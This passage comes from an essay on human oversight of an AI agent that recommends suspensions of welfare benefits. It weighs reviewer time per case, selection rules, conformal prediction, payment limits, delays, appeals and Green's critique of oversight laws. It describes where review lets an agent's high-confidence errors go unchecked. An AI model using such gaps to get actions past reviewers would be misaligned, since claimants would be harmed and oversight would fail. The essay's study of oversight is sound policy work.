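The agency should also measure mistaken refusals and compare results between groups of claimants. Green recommends continually tracking overrides for racial disparities, since one study found that judges' use of risk scores changed over time. Lumbroso proposes that each recorded decision state what would have changed it. Caseworker-218 might write, "I would have refused if the file showed a hospital stay since August." An auditor could then give her a similar file that does show one and check whether she refuses it. Lumbroso offers examples from his own software projects but no controlled test. The agency would have to require this statement for both approvals and refusals, or it would repeat the Polish mistake of making disagreement harder than agreement.

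Measurement can also show reviewers whether their work has an effect, which they often can't see. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that it had an effect. The study is small and didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. Still, a caseworker who learns that her refusal to approve an automated decision kept someone housed has more reason to review the next case carefully.

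### Fifty seconds or seventeen minutes

Organisations can require reviewers to work at an impossible speed without intending to. If the benefits agent recommends 1,000 suspensions a day and the agency has two reviewers who each work seven hours, they have about 50 seconds per case. If they review only 50 of those cases, they have about 17 minutes for each.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with a similar task. Experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't compare different time limits, so they can't show how many cases a person can review well.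 The five-minute interviews in Poland show what happens at one extreme, but they don't establish a safe limit either.

With no established limit, the agency has to choose between quick review of everything and careful review of a selection. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors they see in 50 seconds and 80% of those they see in 17 minutes. These rates are invented, but the comparison works for any others:

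careful review of a selection catches more errors if s × c₁₇ > c₅₀

Here s is the share of all wrong recommendations that are in the selection, and c₁₇ and c₅₀ are the catch rates at the two speeds. With the invented rates, the selection must contain more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

| Method | Wrong cases that reviewers open | Wrong cases caught | Wrong cases left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
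| All 1,000 cases, 50 seconds each | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 random cases, 17 minutes each | 2.5 on average | 2 | 48 |
| 50 cases from a good selection rule, 17 minutes each | 20 | 16 | 34 |

Random selection is the right way to measure errors, but it protects claimants the least. A good selection rule protects them better than reading every case quickly, but it leaves 30 wrong suspensions that no person has reviewed.

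Those 30 are unlikely to be random. If the rule selects cases in which the agent has low confidence, it will miss the agent's high-confidence errors. The woman in hospital is one of these, because her record shows two unanswered letters and an empty hospital field, and nothing in it contradicts the suspension. A rule that selected claimants who had always replied before might include her, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

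Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to select cases for review, called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The system acts alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. But with a 95% guarantee, one set in 20 can still lack the right answer, and nobody reviews that set if it has only one answer.

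In the EU, the 950 suspensions not selected for review would be solely automated decisions, so the agency would need a law that permits them. The agency would also be ignoring the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to require approval for high-impact actions.

### Protecting the people outside the selection

The agency can reduce the harm from the 34 remaining errors with safeguards that don't depend on a reviewer noticing them, and access limits are the quickest. The payment system could require a reviewer's approval for a full suspension and let the agent withhold at most a fifth of a payment in other cases. The 30 people whose files nobody opened would then temporarily lose only part of their income. A daily limit on the number of unreviewed reductions would also contain a fault that suddenly affected thousands of claimants.

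A delay gives the claimant time to supply evidence missing from the file. If every reduction or suspension takes effect two weeks after a notice, and 15 of the 34 people reply with evidence in time, 19 wrong decisions remain. A delay can thus correct errors that a reviewer couldn't find in the file, however carefully they read it. But a third letter won't help the woman in hospital, who hasn't answered the first two. The notice has to reach her another way, such as by text message or through a relative she has named.

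Appeals come last and depend most on the person harmed. If five of the 19 people appeal and win, 14 decisions stay wrong. Green objects that a right to request human review makes people act after the damage has begun, when many lack the means and knowledge to do so. The agency can reduce the harm by paying the full benefit during an appeal and by counting successful appeals as errors to investigate.

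Delaying suspensions can cost much more than hiring reviewers. Spending 17 minutes on each of the day's 1,000 cases would take 40 reviewers, who would cost €12,000 at €300 each. If the average benefit is €100 a week, delaying 950 correct suspensions by two weeks would cost €190,000 for each day's decisions, less whatever the agency can recover. Under these invented figures, reading every file carefully would cost about an eighth of what the correct suspensions save in their first week. The technology therefore doesn't require an agency to assign only two reviewers to 1,000 cases; that is a budget decision.

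| Remedy | What supports it? | Cost at 1,000 cases a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Laboratory only, and no overall gain | Up to 40 reviewers, if each reads the whole file |
| Explanations | Laboratory only; sources people can check did better than factor displays | Mostly software |
| Independent evidence | One strong workplace study, without random assignment | About 12 reviewers for five-minute calls |
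| Second reviewer | Long use in medicine; can fail when mistakes are shared | Twice the staff, or half the time |
| Planted errors | Good as a measure; training studies suggest some improvement | One of 50 careful reviews a day |
| Reopened approvals | Sound as a measure; little direct protection | A fifth of two reviewers' time for ten cases |
| Workload limits | Failures under extreme time pressure, but no tested limit | 40 reviewers at 17 minutes per case |

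### Should an agency have to prove that review works?

Most rules on oversight don't require such measurements. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts about human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that staff keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people mostly lack. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they tend to override the wrong ones.

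Green's second criticism, which is more serious for a government, is that a reviewer who can't catch errors still makes the system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it is, it needs to be accurate however much discretion the judge has.

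Human review also gives agency leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the city's police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the facial recognition system all blamed the investigation. The investigators did do poor work, but they hadn't chosen the software.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show that people can oversee the system and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Some uses would stay forbidden even with excellent reviewers, because accuracy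 doesn't make an unjust purpose acceptable.

The benefits agency could run such a test on closed cases whose correct outcome it knows. Some caseworkers would see the agent's recommendation and others would not, and all would work at the speed the agency expects in practice. If the caseworkers who saw the recommendation wrongly stopped more payments than the others, the agency would have to change the system or drop it.

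Green's summary of the evidence is too pessimistic in places. He mentions the Allegheny County hotline as an exception, and Sterz and colleagues cite other operators who caught a machine's errors. These cases don't undermine his proposal, which assumes only that good review is hard to predict from an organisation chart. The difference between the hotline workers and the Polish counsellors supports that assumption.

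A more practical objection is that a test before launch may overstate how well caseworkers review decisions. Caseworkers who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully than usual, and an experiment of a few hours can't show how months of repetitive files affect them. The agency would therefore have to keep planting errors and reopening approvals after launch, which fits Green's call for continued monitoring. Green also favours human decisions by default when the evidence is unclear, but an agency may have no better evidence about how well its staff decide without the algorithm, so it should test them both with and without it.

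### What else a reviewer is for

An agency that measures only errors may overlook other reasons for involving a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill.

| Role | What it could mean at the benefits agency |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | Stopping a wrong or biased suspension |
| Resilience | Paying claimants by hand when the system breaks down |
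| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Listening to a claimant before stopping her income |
| Accountability | Answering for the decision at an appeal |
| Stand-in | Representing human judgment in an automated process |
| Friction | Slowing down a process that could otherwise do harm too quickly |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a person in a job |
| Interface | Helping claimants deal with the system |

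Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole arrangement of person and machine, and specifying the person's role in it. They object to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they see a weakness in an algorithm, notice that people don't share it and add a person without asking how the two will work together. Rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices offer examples of the broader approach, because they cover design, staffing and organisation as well as the operator. Crootof and colleagues take no position on which decisions a machine should make, partly because they disagree with one another.

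This weakens Green's case in one respect. A caseworker who never catches an error may still explain a decision to a claimant and help her appeal, and a test of accuracy wouldn't measure that. But these roles don't justify rubber-stamping. Someone who signs after 50 seconds can't give honest reasons or listen to the claimant, and barely slows the process. She can still take the blame and keep her job, but those two roles help the woman in hospital least.

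Protecting jobs is still a legitimate aim. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that unions and labour advocates see review requirements as vital when automation threatens their members' work. It cites a 2026 Washington State law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A legislature that wants to protect jobs should say so and not rely on the same rule to protect patients, because the rule can preserve a reviewer's job without giving the reviewer time to read the cases.

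The best reason to keep individual review is that some facts matter in only one case. Managers can improve the filing system and auditors can find patterns, but this work mostly helps later claimants. Green accepts this much, and argues that decisions that depend on a person's circumstances need human discretion and are poorly suited to algorithms. When the woman finally calls from the hospital, she needs someone who can open the file, believe the letter and restore her payment that day.
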